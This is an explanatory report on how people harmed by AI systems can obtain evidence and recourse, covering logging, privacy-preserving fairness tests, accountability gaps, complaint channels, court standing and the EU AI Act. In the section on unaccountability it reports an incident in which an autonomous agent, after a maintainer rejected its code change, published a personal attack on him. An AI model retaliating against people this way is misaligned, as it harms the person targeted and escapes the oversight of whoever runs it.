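Keeping more records does not necessarily give a harmed person better evidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) finds that developers often keep detailed logs for fixing faults, while the person whose account or work changed gets no equivalent record. A log may show that an agent sent a message, but not who authorised the recipient or who can retract it. The paper recommends a way to extract the minimum evidence a dispute needs. For the mother in the welfare case, this would be the score, the register entry behind it, the date of the suspension and the name of the official who approved it. She would not need the city to keep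 her neighbours' remarks. If she complained about the questioning itself, a note of whom the investigators visited might be enough.

### Sensitive data in fairness tests

A tester who wants to compare errors between ethnic groups has to know or estimate who belongs to each group. The resulting list could be used to harm the people on it. In July 2026 the European Union added Article 4a to its AI Act, which lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Providers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They must also record why they needed it. A later auditor can therefore read their reasons but, without the data, may be unable to repeat the test.

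LinkedIn tests for racial bias without keeping a list of its members' races. Only about 6% of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). LinkedIn therefore uses census figures and each member's surname and location to estimate the probability that the member belongs to each group. One team holds these estimates and another holds the results of the AI system under test. The first team adds up the encrypted results, weighted by the probabilities, without being able to read them. The second team decrypts only the totals, and LinkedIn deletes the data about individual members.

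The researchers, all LinkedIn employees, found no statistically significant bias in two ranking systems, but their method can understate bias. If a surname and location reveal little about someone's race, that person's result counts towards every group, which makes the groups look more alike. The test also leaves out residents of some states because of local privacy laws. A member who suspects the software ranked her low because of her race could not use the test as evidence, because it produces no result for her.

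*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) considers a method for people who volunteer their data. Suppose a job applicant's ethnic group has the code 3. A trusted organisation picks a random number, such as 40, and calculates 3 + 40 = 43 and 3 − 40 = −37. It gives one result to the employer and keeps the other. Neither number alone reveals the code, but their average is 3. With multi-party computation, the organisation and the employer can then work out each group's hiring rate without recovering anyone's code. The applicant still has to trust the organisation to delete the code it received at the start.

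Such a test also needs enough volunteers. In a survey of 833 job seekers in Europe by He and colleagues, respondents who were asked directly what mattered to them prioritized privacy risks, such as what information the test would collect. When they chose between imagined tests, they gave more weight to the fairness goal and to payment. These were hypothetical choices by people who would not usually face violence if the data leaked, so they are weak evidence of what an Afghan learner would agree to.

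### The deleted faces in South Wales

Deleting data can also prevent a fairness test. South Wales Police used cameras and software to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Most people did not match, and the police deleted their data almost immediately. Edward Bridges, whose image the cameras may have captured twice, took the police to court. He argued, among other things, that they had never properly considered whether the software made more mistakes with women and ethnic minorities.

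In reply, a police officer reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and concluded that he had seen no bias. The alerts were wrong more often for women (82%) than for men (66%), partly because two people on the watchlist had faces so generic that they matched many others. He classed the people in 98.5% of the false alerts as "white north European".

He could not have known, because he had no figures for everyone who had walked past. Suppose the total was 100,000. About three of the false alerts concerned people from other groups, and what those three alerts mean depends on how many such people there were:

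| | If 500 passers-by were from other groups | If 10,000 passers-by were from other groups |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts for people from other groups | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | 3 of 10,000 (0.03%) |
| False alerts for white north Europeans | 205 of 99,500 (0.21%) | 205 of 90,000 (0.23%) |

In the first case, the software makes about three times as many mistakes with people from other groups. In the second, it makes far fewer.

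In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that the police could not have the missing figures because the underlying data were deleted as a safeguard. It still ruled against them on this point, without finding that the software was biased. Public bodies in Britain must consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes, and the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The manufacturer had refused to release details of its training data, but the court held that this did not excuse the police.

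Chappidi and colleagues cite the case as an example of deletion hindering oversight. But the police could have tested the software on volunteers whose sex and ethnicity they knew, while still deleting the faces of passers-by. Volunteers may behave differently from a crowd outside a stadium, but the test would have supplied the missing denominator.

### A support chatbot and an investigator

Traces from volunteers cannot replace real traces when the aim is to find someone. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who build, study or govern AI systems used against human trafficking. Two of them, identified only as N and E, treat traces in opposite ways.

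N's organisation runs a chatbot that offers information and support to people who may be victims of exploitation. N designed it for users who might have "an abuser looking over their shoulder". It has no accounts and does not collect IP addresses. Sessions reset after two hours of inactivity, and a button lets the user leave quickly. Contracts limit what data outside suppliers may keep.

E investigates exploitation using data from the dark web, internet traffic, online advertising and other sources. According to E, investigators use these traces to find people whom nobody has reported missing. E called protecting data at all costs "kind of a hindrance to the cause" and understood privacy mainly as a duty to secure data already collected.

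N worries that a trafficker will discover a victim's request for help, while E worries that victims will go unnoticed. A woman who escapes might want to use her conversations with the chatbot as evidence against the trafficker, or to complain that it gave her bad advice, but N's organisation may have no record of them. E's methods could preserve evidence against the trafficker, but they could also flag people who were never trafficked. The researchers note that features of escort advertisements that investigators treat as signs of trafficking also appear in consensual sex work.

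K, another interviewee who builds tools for police and border agencies, did not share E's view. K saw the benefits of linking personal data but thought that identifying individuals made a system much riskier, and considered the resulting limits on investigators "completely justified for human rights".

Others kept some data and gave up the rest. G, who works for an international organisation, does not share records of assisted victims with law enforcement. Instead of the real records, researchers get synthetic data that imitate their patterns. G conceded that someone might be able to reverse-engineer the synthetic data in future. B's team was building a screening tool for workers, and frontline staff wanted photographs to tell apart people with similar names. The team left photographs out because it judged them too dangerous for the workers, although staff may now find it harder to match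 a worker with the right answers.

The interviews cannot settle who is right. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on practitioners' own accounts and did not interview survivors, so they have no evidence on whether the chatbot kept anyone safe or whether E's data led to a rescue. The interviews do show that designers must first decide whom the evidence is for. A detective looking for a trafficker needs data about people, while a user with a complaint about the chatbot's advice mainly needs records of what the chatbot did.

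### Six ways to keep less

Jenkins and colleagues describe a "traceability paradox", in which the logs that support accountability become a form of surveillance. They suggest several layers of records with different access rules, and shorter retention for routine conversations than for evidence a regulator needs. They add that engineering alone cannot determine how much to keep. Each of the main options gives up some evidence:

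| Measure | Exposure it removes | Evidence it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the system but not the person | Files that link a user to a conversation | What the system told that user |
| Short retention | Old conversations that a relative, thief or court could obtain | Proof of harm that someone notices after the deadline |
| Records held by the user | The provider's copy | Patterns across users, and everything if the user has to wipe the phone |
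| Aggregate reporting | Individual cases in what the provider shares | Individual cases, and harms too rare to show up in totals |
| Differential privacy | Certainty about any one person's data | Precision, especially for small groups |
| Cryptographic attestation | The need to show outsiders the model or the full records | Whether the answer was any good |

Behmanush and colleagues used short retention themselves, deleting the recordings of their design sessions once they had transcribed them. This prevents anyone from identifying a participant by her voice, but also from checking the transcripts against the recordings.

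Records held by the user work better on a private phone than on a shared one. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), which concerns AI built into a device's operating system, also warns that audit logs are sensitive and need access controls and retention rules.

#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise so that a result reveals little about any one person. In the version that LinkedIn applies to its survey answers, the noise goes into each answer before anyone analyses it. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit. For any two true answers *x* and *x′*, and any set of possible outputs *S*:

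probability that *x* gives an output in *S* ≤ e^ε × probability that *x′* gives an output in *S*

A smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy. Suppose a provider asks 1,000 learners whether anyone has punished them over a saved chat, and 100 would truthfully answer yes. With ε at about 1.1, the software sends the true answer 75% of the time and the opposite answer 25% of the time. The provider can then expect 75 yeses from the 100 learners who were punished and 225 from the 900 who were not, or 300 in total. Because it knows the odds of a flip, it can work back to the true share:

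(0.30 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.10, or 10%

Only one in four of the recorded yeses is true, so a relative who found one could not be sure it was true, and a learner could not use it to prove that she had been punished. The noise also raises the margin of error from about 2 percentage points to about 6. With 100 learners, the margin would be about 18 points, which is too wide to be useful. Tests by Zaccour and colleagues, as reported by He and colleagues, showed a similar pattern. They produced reliable fairness figures from 1,000 people with ε at about 0.5, but needed more than 5,000 with ε at about 0.05.

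The noise added by differential privacy hides a learner's answer, but if the provider records who took part, the list still shows that she uses the tutor.

#### Cryptographic attestation

Attestation helps when outsiders do not trust the organisation that keeps the records. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes it for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. The model runs in a protected part of a computer chip, which the computer's operator cannot read or alter. The system produces a signed record of the time, the score, and hashes of the application, the model and the scoring rules. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An appeal board can therefore confirm, without seeing the model, that the agency ran its declared model on the application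 it had received.

Bicakci stresses that this does not show the score was fair or correct. A stronger alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, can show mathematically that a computer followed the right steps without revealing the data, but it still needs far too much computation for large language models.

A tutoring company could store a signed hash of each chat and delete the text. If the learner later produced the exact text, the company could not deny that its tutor had written it, but the hash would not help her if nobody had kept the text. The company would also need to mix a secret random number into each hash. Otherwise, someone could test whether she had asked a common question by hashing likely chats and looking for a match.

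### What could a harmed learner still prove?

A tutor for the Afghan learners could combine several of these measures:

- The learner does not register, and a chat disappears from the phone when she presses a button or has been inactive for a short time.
- The provider deletes the text from its servers soon afterwards and builds no profile of her. To continue a course, she types the number of her last lesson.
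- The provider keeps a dated copy of every version of the tutor, with its instructions, default settings and test results. An outside body holds hashes of these files, so that the provider cannot quietly change them.
- A button lets her report a dangerous answer to an organisation outside the company. It sends the answer and the country, but not her own messages.
- If she chooses, she can send a signed copy of a chat to someone she trusts outside the household.

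Under this design, the lesson number would let the women resume short lessons, but the tutor could not give them the progress summaries they asked for. The report button also carries some risk, because an answer may repeat what the learner wrote, such as her brother's working hours. The organisation would have to remove such details before storing the answer.

Suppose a learner follows this tutor's advice to study in an internet café and is beaten for it. She could prove some parts of her complaint much more easily than others.

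| What she needs to show | Could she prove it? | The evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor tends to give this advice | Yes | Tests on the archived version |
| The company had received warnings | Yes, if other learners had reported similar answers | Dated reports held outside the company |
| The tutor gave the advice to her | Only if someone kept a copy | The signed chat |
| She followed the advice and someone punished her | Not from the tutor's records | Her own testimony, witnesses or medical records |

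Deleting the chat history mainly removes her proof that the tutor gave her the advice. Even a complete history would not prove that someone had beaten her.

Her case would be easier to prove if she had suffered a trace harm. Suppose an earlier version of the tutor saved chats by default and her brother found one. The fault would lie in a setting that was the same for every user, and the archive would show when the company introduced the setting and what the company knew at the time. She would still have to show that her brother found the chat, but she would not need the company to have kept a copy. Boundary harm is harder to prove because the fault lies in one answer, and the tutor may answer the same question differently the next day.

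Testing the archived version can fill part of this gap. If investigators put her question to it 1,000 times and it recommended an internet café 400 times, her account would be easy to believe. If it never did so, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%, because a rate of 0.3% would have only a 5% chance of producing no such answer in 1,000 attempts. But a tutor that gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of chats will still give it about 100 times in 100,000 chats. Finding no such answer would therefore weaken her claim without showing that she was lying. Her earlier messages may also have influenced the answer, and investigators could reconstruct them only from her memory.

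How much this matters depends on what she wants. The archive and the tests would supply the evidence for an order to change the tutor even if she never gave her name, but compensation would require evidence about her. She could send a copy of each chat to someone she trusts, but she would have to do so before she knew which advice was dangerous, and the message might leave another trace on the phone. N's team was considering a related feature to connect chatbot users with human advocates, but was still working out how to obtain consent and transfer sensitive information safely.

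The other option is to accept weaker proof. Since the provider chose to delete the chats, a forum could decide not to hold the missing copy against the learner. It could also rely on her testimony if tests showed that the tutor often gave such advice. Some people would then make false claims, and a provider might respond by keeping every chat to defend itself. A low standard of proof is therefore easier to justify for modest payments than for large ones.

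None of this would work if the provider also deleted its old versions and settings. Those files contain nothing about the learner, so her safety is no reason to destroy them.

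## Who must answer, and to whom, when the authorities are part of the danger?

An archive may prove that a tutoring company saved every learner's chats by default. That proof achieves little unless someone has to answer for the choice and a learner can complain without alerting the government that banned her from school. Researchers have spent much longer studying who must answer for such choices than where a learner in her position could complain.

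### Four ways to avoid blame

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that stop people from answering for harm done by computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she co-wrote, revised them in 2022 for systems that learn from data.

| Barrier | Why nobody answers | What machine learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people contributed that nobody can tell whose work caused the harm | Companies build on models that other companies trained |
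| Bugs | People treat software errors as inevitable | Some errors look like a normal part of statistics |
| Blaming the computer | The machine seems to have made the decision | Developers call their systems intelligent |
| Ownership without liability | Companies keep the profits and disclaim the harm | Companies also cite trade secrets to keep auditors out |

A tutoring company could use all four. It could say that the chat history came with another firm's software, that the advice about the internet café was a glitch, that the model chose the words, and that the learner had accepted the terms of service.

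Companies can also switch between excuses. Suppose engineers promise that their software classifies images of possible skin cancers with 94% accuracy. When it gets 60 of the first 1,000 wrong, they say this is what they promised. When it later gets 120 of 1,000 wrong, they blame a bug. In neither case have they explained who decided that 94% was good enough.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* doesn't treat the barriers as permanent. Researchers responded to unequal error rates by demanding better training methods, when they could have dismissed the disparities as bugs or as a fact of statistics. For harms with many contributors, the paper recommends strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, so that victims wouldn't have to find out which contributor was at fault.

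### The nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of its human operator.

Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and the reactor lost cooling water, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. But the managers had known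 for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that they were blamed while the designers, managers and regulators largely were not.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

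In the welfare case, the official who approved the suspension could become a moral crumple zone, especially if the software never showed how old the register entry was. A user can also become one. If a tutoring company says a learner should have deleted her history, it blames her for a danger its own default setting created.

### Can there be nobody to blame?

*No One to Blame* argues that some arrangements make accountability unachievable however hard people try, which it calls "constitutive AI unaccountability". The researchers used 15 publications and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that contribute to this. For example, the person formally in charge may have no authority to intervene, or engineers may never have heard of the standards that apply to them. Interviewees often raised the second problem, but none of the 15 publications mentioned it.

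The researchers then looked for the 20 conditions in OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and found 17. They drew partly on an incident from February 2026, in which an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used code library. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent had a human-looking identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors, and its licence disclaims all liability.

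The result of 17 out of 20 is less serious than it sounds. Two of the diagnostic questions ask whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand, experience or learn from consequences. By the researchers' reasoning, the answer to both is no for every AI system, including welfare software with a known owner. The researchers also chose OpenClaw because it is unusually autonomous.

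The claim that effort cannot help is also a narrow one, because accountability is impossible in principle only where it depends on capacities that AI lacks, such as experiencing punishment. The researchers say that existing measures can resolve some of the other conditions, such as an unclear division of work within a company. Most of the rest would require new rules or incentives. Effort can help even where the agent itself cannot answer, because a person or organisation still chose to run it, and a law requiring people to register their agents could have identified them.

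*No One to Blame* is more convincing about what effort can achieve within an existing arrangement. Even if OpenClaw's contributors had written better documentation, the maintainer would not have known from it who was running the agent.

### Responsibility that follows control

When several parties could answer, one way to choose between them is to ask who controlled the exposure. One expert made this point about privacy in a survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), writing that "responsibility should track control over exposure" and should also depend on who deals directly with the people whose data are at risk. The survey asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts rate a question, read one another's anonymous reasons and may then change their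 ratings.

That expert concluded that the deployer should answer first, because it decides what to log, how long to keep it, who can read it, and which model to buy and on what terms. The model's developer comes second because it usually doesn't know the users or what they have agreed to.

The panel as a whole did not adopt this principle. Across most risks, it gave the highest responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies). It considered users and affected people the most vulnerable but gave them at most moderate responsibility. The difference may come partly from the question, since Saeri and colleagues did not ask separately who could act, who should act and whose failure would be decisive. The panel's answer is a problem for an Afghan learner because her government is one of the dangers. About 79% of the experts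 whose region is known came from North America or Europe, where people can more often expect a regulator to protect them.

The control principle works well for trace harm. Suppose a school in exile offers an AI tutor built on a large company's model. The school would answer for leaving chats visible on the phone, and the company for how long its servers keep the text. If the learner used the company's own chatbot instead, the company would answer for both.

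If responsibility depends on who has control now, developers could escape it by giving up control. OpenClaw has no central off switch, so its creators can truthfully say that they cannot stop an agent. But they did control the default template for agents, which included the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." A forum should ask who had control when the harmful choice was made, even if nobody has it now.

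### When a complaint is dangerous

Knowing which company to blame does not help a learner who cannot safely complain about it. The mother in the welfare case can give a judge her name and address, but a learner who went to an Afghan court would first have to reveal that she had been studying, and the court is part of the government that closed her school.

A woman's family may also find out that she has complained. Maubert, Kemp and Haykowska, in *Equipping communities for accountability in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that men own the phones in many places where aid organisations work. If a woman messages a support service for victims of violence, her abusive partner may see it. A complaint about that service's chatbot would carry the same risk.

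People may also depend on the organisation they want to complain about. Rohingya refugees who objected to having their data shared with Myanmar, for example, would have had to confront the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) or the Bangladeshi government, which jointly issued their aid cards. Maubert and colleagues call consent under such pressure "transactional", because people hand over data in exchange for help. They base their account on interviews with 12 practitioners and two workshops, so it reflects what aid workers have seen rather than what recipients reported.

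### Where else could she complain?

Someone who cannot go to her own government has four main alternatives, each with a different weakness.

| Where she complains | Who learns her name | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid organisation running the system | Its staff and perhaps its partners | Correct its own records or stop using the system | It judges its own conduct |
| A regulator in the provider's home country | The regulator and perhaps the provider | Order changes or impose a fine | Its law may not protect her |
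| A group that files a collective complaint | The group, if it keeps names | Seek an order that protects everyone | It may be unable to win compensation for unnamed people |
| An intermediary she trusts | The intermediary | Warn the provider or pass on the complaint | It has no power over the provider |

#### Aid organisations

Aid organisations already run hotlines and complaint boxes, but designed most of them for problems such as late deliveries. Maubert and colleagues found that local staff often cannot correct or delete a record because they have no access to the central database. Partners or technology companies may hold further copies. In one case from Ukraine, people who were refused international aid became automatically ineligible for national support. They could not appeal or get their details removed from the international database.

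Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, argue that no AI system should help determine who gets aid unless people can appeal and a human reviewer has clear authority to reverse the result. The reviewer would also need to understand the system's limits and see records of its inputs and outputs. A reviewer without these powers could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

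In their ongoing tests, Vinck and Pham found that language models recognised plainly stated needs, such as hunger, better than experiences shaped by fear or stigma. An organisation that uses AI to sort its complaints might therefore overlook the people most afraid to speak openly.

Even a good internal appeal leaves the organisation judging itself. People may be unable to take their case to an outside court, because UN agencies such as UNHCR generally have immunity from lawsuits in national courts.

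#### The provider's home regulator

A regulator abroad can be independent of both the provider and the learner's government. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies that process personal data through an establishment in the EU, wherever the people concerned live. An Afghan learner could therefore complain about a tutor run from Dublin. She might have no such right if the provider served Afghan users only from the United States.

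The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices that harm people abroad if important conduct took place in the United States. It can also seek money for foreign victims. However, it does not resolve individual complaints, so it might never act on hers.

#### Collective complaints

An organisation can sometimes complain without naming the people affected. The GDPR allows EU countries to let non-profit organisations bring cases without instructions from those people. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice confirmed that a German consumer federation could sue Meta this way without first identifying individual users. Such a case could force a tutoring company to change its default settings, but an organisation generally needs people's authorisation to seek compensation for them.

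Complaining as a group also changes how the risk of exposure is distributed. Suppose 50 learners complain separately, and each faces a 2% chance that the wrong person finds out. The chance that at least one is discovered is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If a charity instead files one complaint and keeps a list of all 50 names, a 2% chance of a leak is a 2% chance that everyone is discovered, and otherwise nobody is. On average, one learner is exposed either way. The charity lowers that average only if it protects the names better than the learners could, or never records them.

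#### Trusted intermediaries

A teacher, women's organisation or coding school that already knows the learner could act as an intermediary, taking her complaint in person or through a channel she already uses. This may attract less attention than a message to a regulator. Maubert and colleagues consider such relationships essential to accountability, partly because people with little power rarely expect institutions to listen to them.

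An intermediary cannot make a company answer, and the authorities may threaten the intermediary too. It may also soften a complaint to stay on good terms with an aid organisation that funds it. It is most useful when it works with a regulator, because the intermediary can remove details that identify the learner and the regulator can question the provider. The regulator is then the forum, even if it never meets the learner. She would still have to trust the intermediary to describe her problem correctly, because she could not safely correct its account at a hearing.

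### Missing recourse in North Carolina

People can lack recourse in a democracy too, even when complaining is safe. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) examined what residents of North Carolina can do about the state's own AI systems. They interviewed nine members of the council that advises the state on AI and analysed 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them about North Carolina. Their findings describe the rules as of 8 September 2026.

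North Carolina requires its agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems. Its policy also says that an agency "shall provide notice" to people a system may affect. But the policy says it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the state, so a resident cannot use it to make an agency send the notice.

The mother in the welfare case would still have the ordinary rights there to read her case file and to appeal to the county, then to the state and finally to a court. But she would have no specific right to learn that AI had influenced the decision, to challenge its role or to have its error corrected.

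The state published an AI roadmap in July 2026 with 25 recommendations, each with an owner and a deadline. One sets March 2027 as the deadline for disclosing the use of AI in decisions about benefits. For the state's own systems, however, Gaikwad and colleagues found no statute, budget item or agency rule in the roadmap that would turn its recommendations into rights. One council member contrasted the roadmap's recommendations with the budget's mandates. The governor could order inventories without the legislature, but creating a right to sue requires legislation.

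North Carolina regulates other people's AI more strictly than its own. The state has made it a felony to create AI-generated sexual images of identifiable children, and the people depicted can sue. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that inventories and a public roadmap could make the state's own systems look well governed before residents have any way to challenge them. They present this as a risk to test, not as something they observed.

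Agencies may follow the notice policy even though nobody can enforce it, but the study did not interview residents who might know whether they do. The government can also easily withdraw such a duty. A 2024 federal memorandum required US agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI, and its April 2025 replacement dropped the requirement. Colorado has put similar protections in a law that takes effect in January 2027. The law will give consumers notice, correction and human review, though only the attorney general can enforce it.

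### Liability before anyone gets hurt

If a learner reached a court with power over the provider before her brother had opened any chats, the court would have to decide whether exposure alone is a harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* lists lack of standing (the right to bring a case) as one obstacle to accountability.

The leading US decision is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had compared only first and last names when it marked people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. Sergio Ramirez found out when a dealer refused to sell him a car. His lawsuit covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

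TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of these people to businesses. There was no proof that it had sent the other 6,332 reports during the period in question. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people had standing to claim damages for the inaccurate reports. It compared the other alerts to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

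The EU Court of Justice took a different approach in December 2023, in case C-340/21. Hackers had broken into Bulgaria's tax agency and published the data of millions of people. One of the people affected claimed about €510 for the fear that someone would misuse the data, even for blackmail or kidnapping. The court held that such fear can itself be damage under the GDPR, even if nobody has yet misused the data. The claimant must prove the fear, and the national court must check that it is well founded. A month later, the EU court added that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough.

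| | *TransUnion v. Ramirez* | C-340/21 |
|---|---|---|
| What had happened to the data | For 6,332 people, no proven disclosure | Hackers had published them |
| Can a risk of misuse alone justify damages? | No | No, but well-founded fear of it can |
| What the person must also show | A concrete harm, such as disclosure to a business | A breach of the GDPR that caused the fear |

The two courts disagree less than this suggests, because the Bulgarian data had already left the agency. The US court also left open whether distress at knowing about a risk could count as a harm.

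A saved chat that no relative has read resembles the letter in the drawer. Under the US decision, a learner probably could not claim damages in a federal court for that risk alone. She would have a better chance in the EU if the GDPR applied and she could show that saving the chats had breached it. But compensation for fear excludes anyone who doesn't know about the danger. A learner who wrongly believes that her chats are gone won't be afraid, so she may leave the phone where her brother can find it.

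There are good reasons to limit damages for exposure alone. A service with 100 million users might owe money to all of them for one bad setting, although few would be harmed by it. But if people can claim only after they are harmed, many victims will never be able to prove what caused the harm. After the Taliban took over, Afghans could rarely tell whether they had been found through a database or a neighbour.

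Orders to change a system avoid much of this problem. The US Supreme Court accepted that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can justify an order to prevent harm, and European regulators can order a company to comply with the GDPR without proof that anyone has suffered damage. An order to stop saving chats would help the learner more than a small payment, which might itself appear on a bank statement.

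Under the EU court's reasoning, the fear that drove Rohingya refugees into hiding could count as damage. But the GDPR does not apply in Bangladesh, and UNHCR's immunity would generally block a lawsuit.

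## Do impact assessments and rules for high-risk AI catch these harms?

In an impact assessment, an organisation tries to work out what a planned system will do to people while it can still change or drop the plan. Most lawsuits, by contrast, begin after someone has been harmed. Impact assessments are older than AI. Environmental assessors, for example, study how a pipeline or a housing estate would affect water, soil and air before anyone builds it.

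An assessment of the city's welfare software might go as follows:

1. The city describes the software and what officials will do with the scores.
2. It chooses which effects to measure, such as wrongful suspensions.
3. It estimates what would happen without the software. If caseworkers wrongly suspend 300 families a year and the city expects 200 with the software, the impact is 100 fewer.
4. It proposes ways to reduce the remaining harm, such as phoning every family before stopping its money.
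5. It submits the results to a body that can approve the plan, demand changes or stop it.

### Impacts and harms

Metcalf and colleagues argue that an "impact" in such an assessment is a standard measure that the people involved have agreed to use in place of the harm itself, which happens to particular people and depends on their circumstances. They call impacts "constructed" because someone has to decide what to measure, even when the thing measured is real, such as pollutants in a river. A measurement of those pollutants does not describe the child who falls ill. Assessors can also set the limit in the wrong place. Regulators once permitted levels of lead that were later found to damage children's thinking and behaviour.

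The city's figure of 100 fewer suspensions could be correct and still leave out what the neighbours learned when investigators questioned them. If officials worked to improve the figure, they might do nothing about the questioning.

The paper's main example is an assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which the company commissioned in 2018 after about 650,000 Rohingya had fled the country to Bangladesh. The consultants examined effects on rights such as security, privacy and free expression, and found, for instance, that Facebook might fail to remove accounts that incited violence. But according to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants did not describe what had happened to people as a result, did not mention the refugee crisis, and referred to genocide only twice.

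The assessment, together with public pressure, led Facebook to remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including its commander-in-chief's. The paper's argument rests on a few cases and the history of assessments in other fields, so it shows how a measure can miss a harm but not how often this happens.

Metcalf and colleagues also ask who judges the result of an assessment. A company that commissions a human rights assessment usually decides for itself what to do about the findings, so it is both the actor being held to account and the forum that judges it. Canada's government requires its departments to complete an electronic questionnaire before they automate decisions. The questions cover, for example, whether the stakes are very high and whether the effects are reversible, and the answers determine a risk level. Critics call this shallow because a department can answer without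 explaining how its system works. Over time, organisations that assess themselves can also come to define what compliance means.

### High-risk status under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk AI systems", a legal category that differs from the high-risk settings described so far. A system is in this category if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The listed purposes include deciding who gets welfare benefits, sorting job applications, scoring credit and marking exams.

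The provider determines the intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) have a section on the concept. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that providers must describe the purpose consistently in all their materials, and providers of general-purpose systems must also describe their potential uses. Because the list is based on purpose, it includes the welfare software in every neighbourhood and leaves out any system with an unlisted purpose, even if some of its users would be beaten for using it.

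A provider can also conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this conclusion and register the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, removed the requirement to include a summary of the provider's reasons in the registration, though national authorities can still request the full assessment.

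The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including a duty to tell people when they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

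If the city's software is on the market before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the mother may have to wait until August 2030 for the Act's protections. A private employer's older system may never have to comply unless its design changes.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

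### Logs, rights assessments and the register

Once the rules apply, Article 12 will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, to help trace dangerous situations and monitor the system. Articles 19 and 26 will require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These logs could help the mother prove when the software scored her. They could also expose people, though the Act does not require a provider to log every word a user types.

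Article 26 also requires a deployer to tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or assists decisions about them. The mother would therefore learn that software had scored her.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an account of exposure. Before using a system listed in Annex III, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess its effect on fundamental rights. Lenders and insurers must also do this for some uses, but systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the organisation must identify the groups likely to be affected "in the specific context" and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe how it will use the system, how people will oversee it, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

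A careful city could therefore include the neighbours in its assessment. If it describes the whole process, from score to home visit, it can hardly avoid asking what the visit reveals. A less careful city could list only "wrongful suspension" as a risk. Either city must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market for AI systems, but it can start using the system without the authority's approval. It does not have to consult affected groups.

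The 2026 amendment lets deployers copy relevant parts of a data protection assessment into this one, and requires the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire. Copying saves work, but a danger missing from the first assessment is then likely to be missing from the second.

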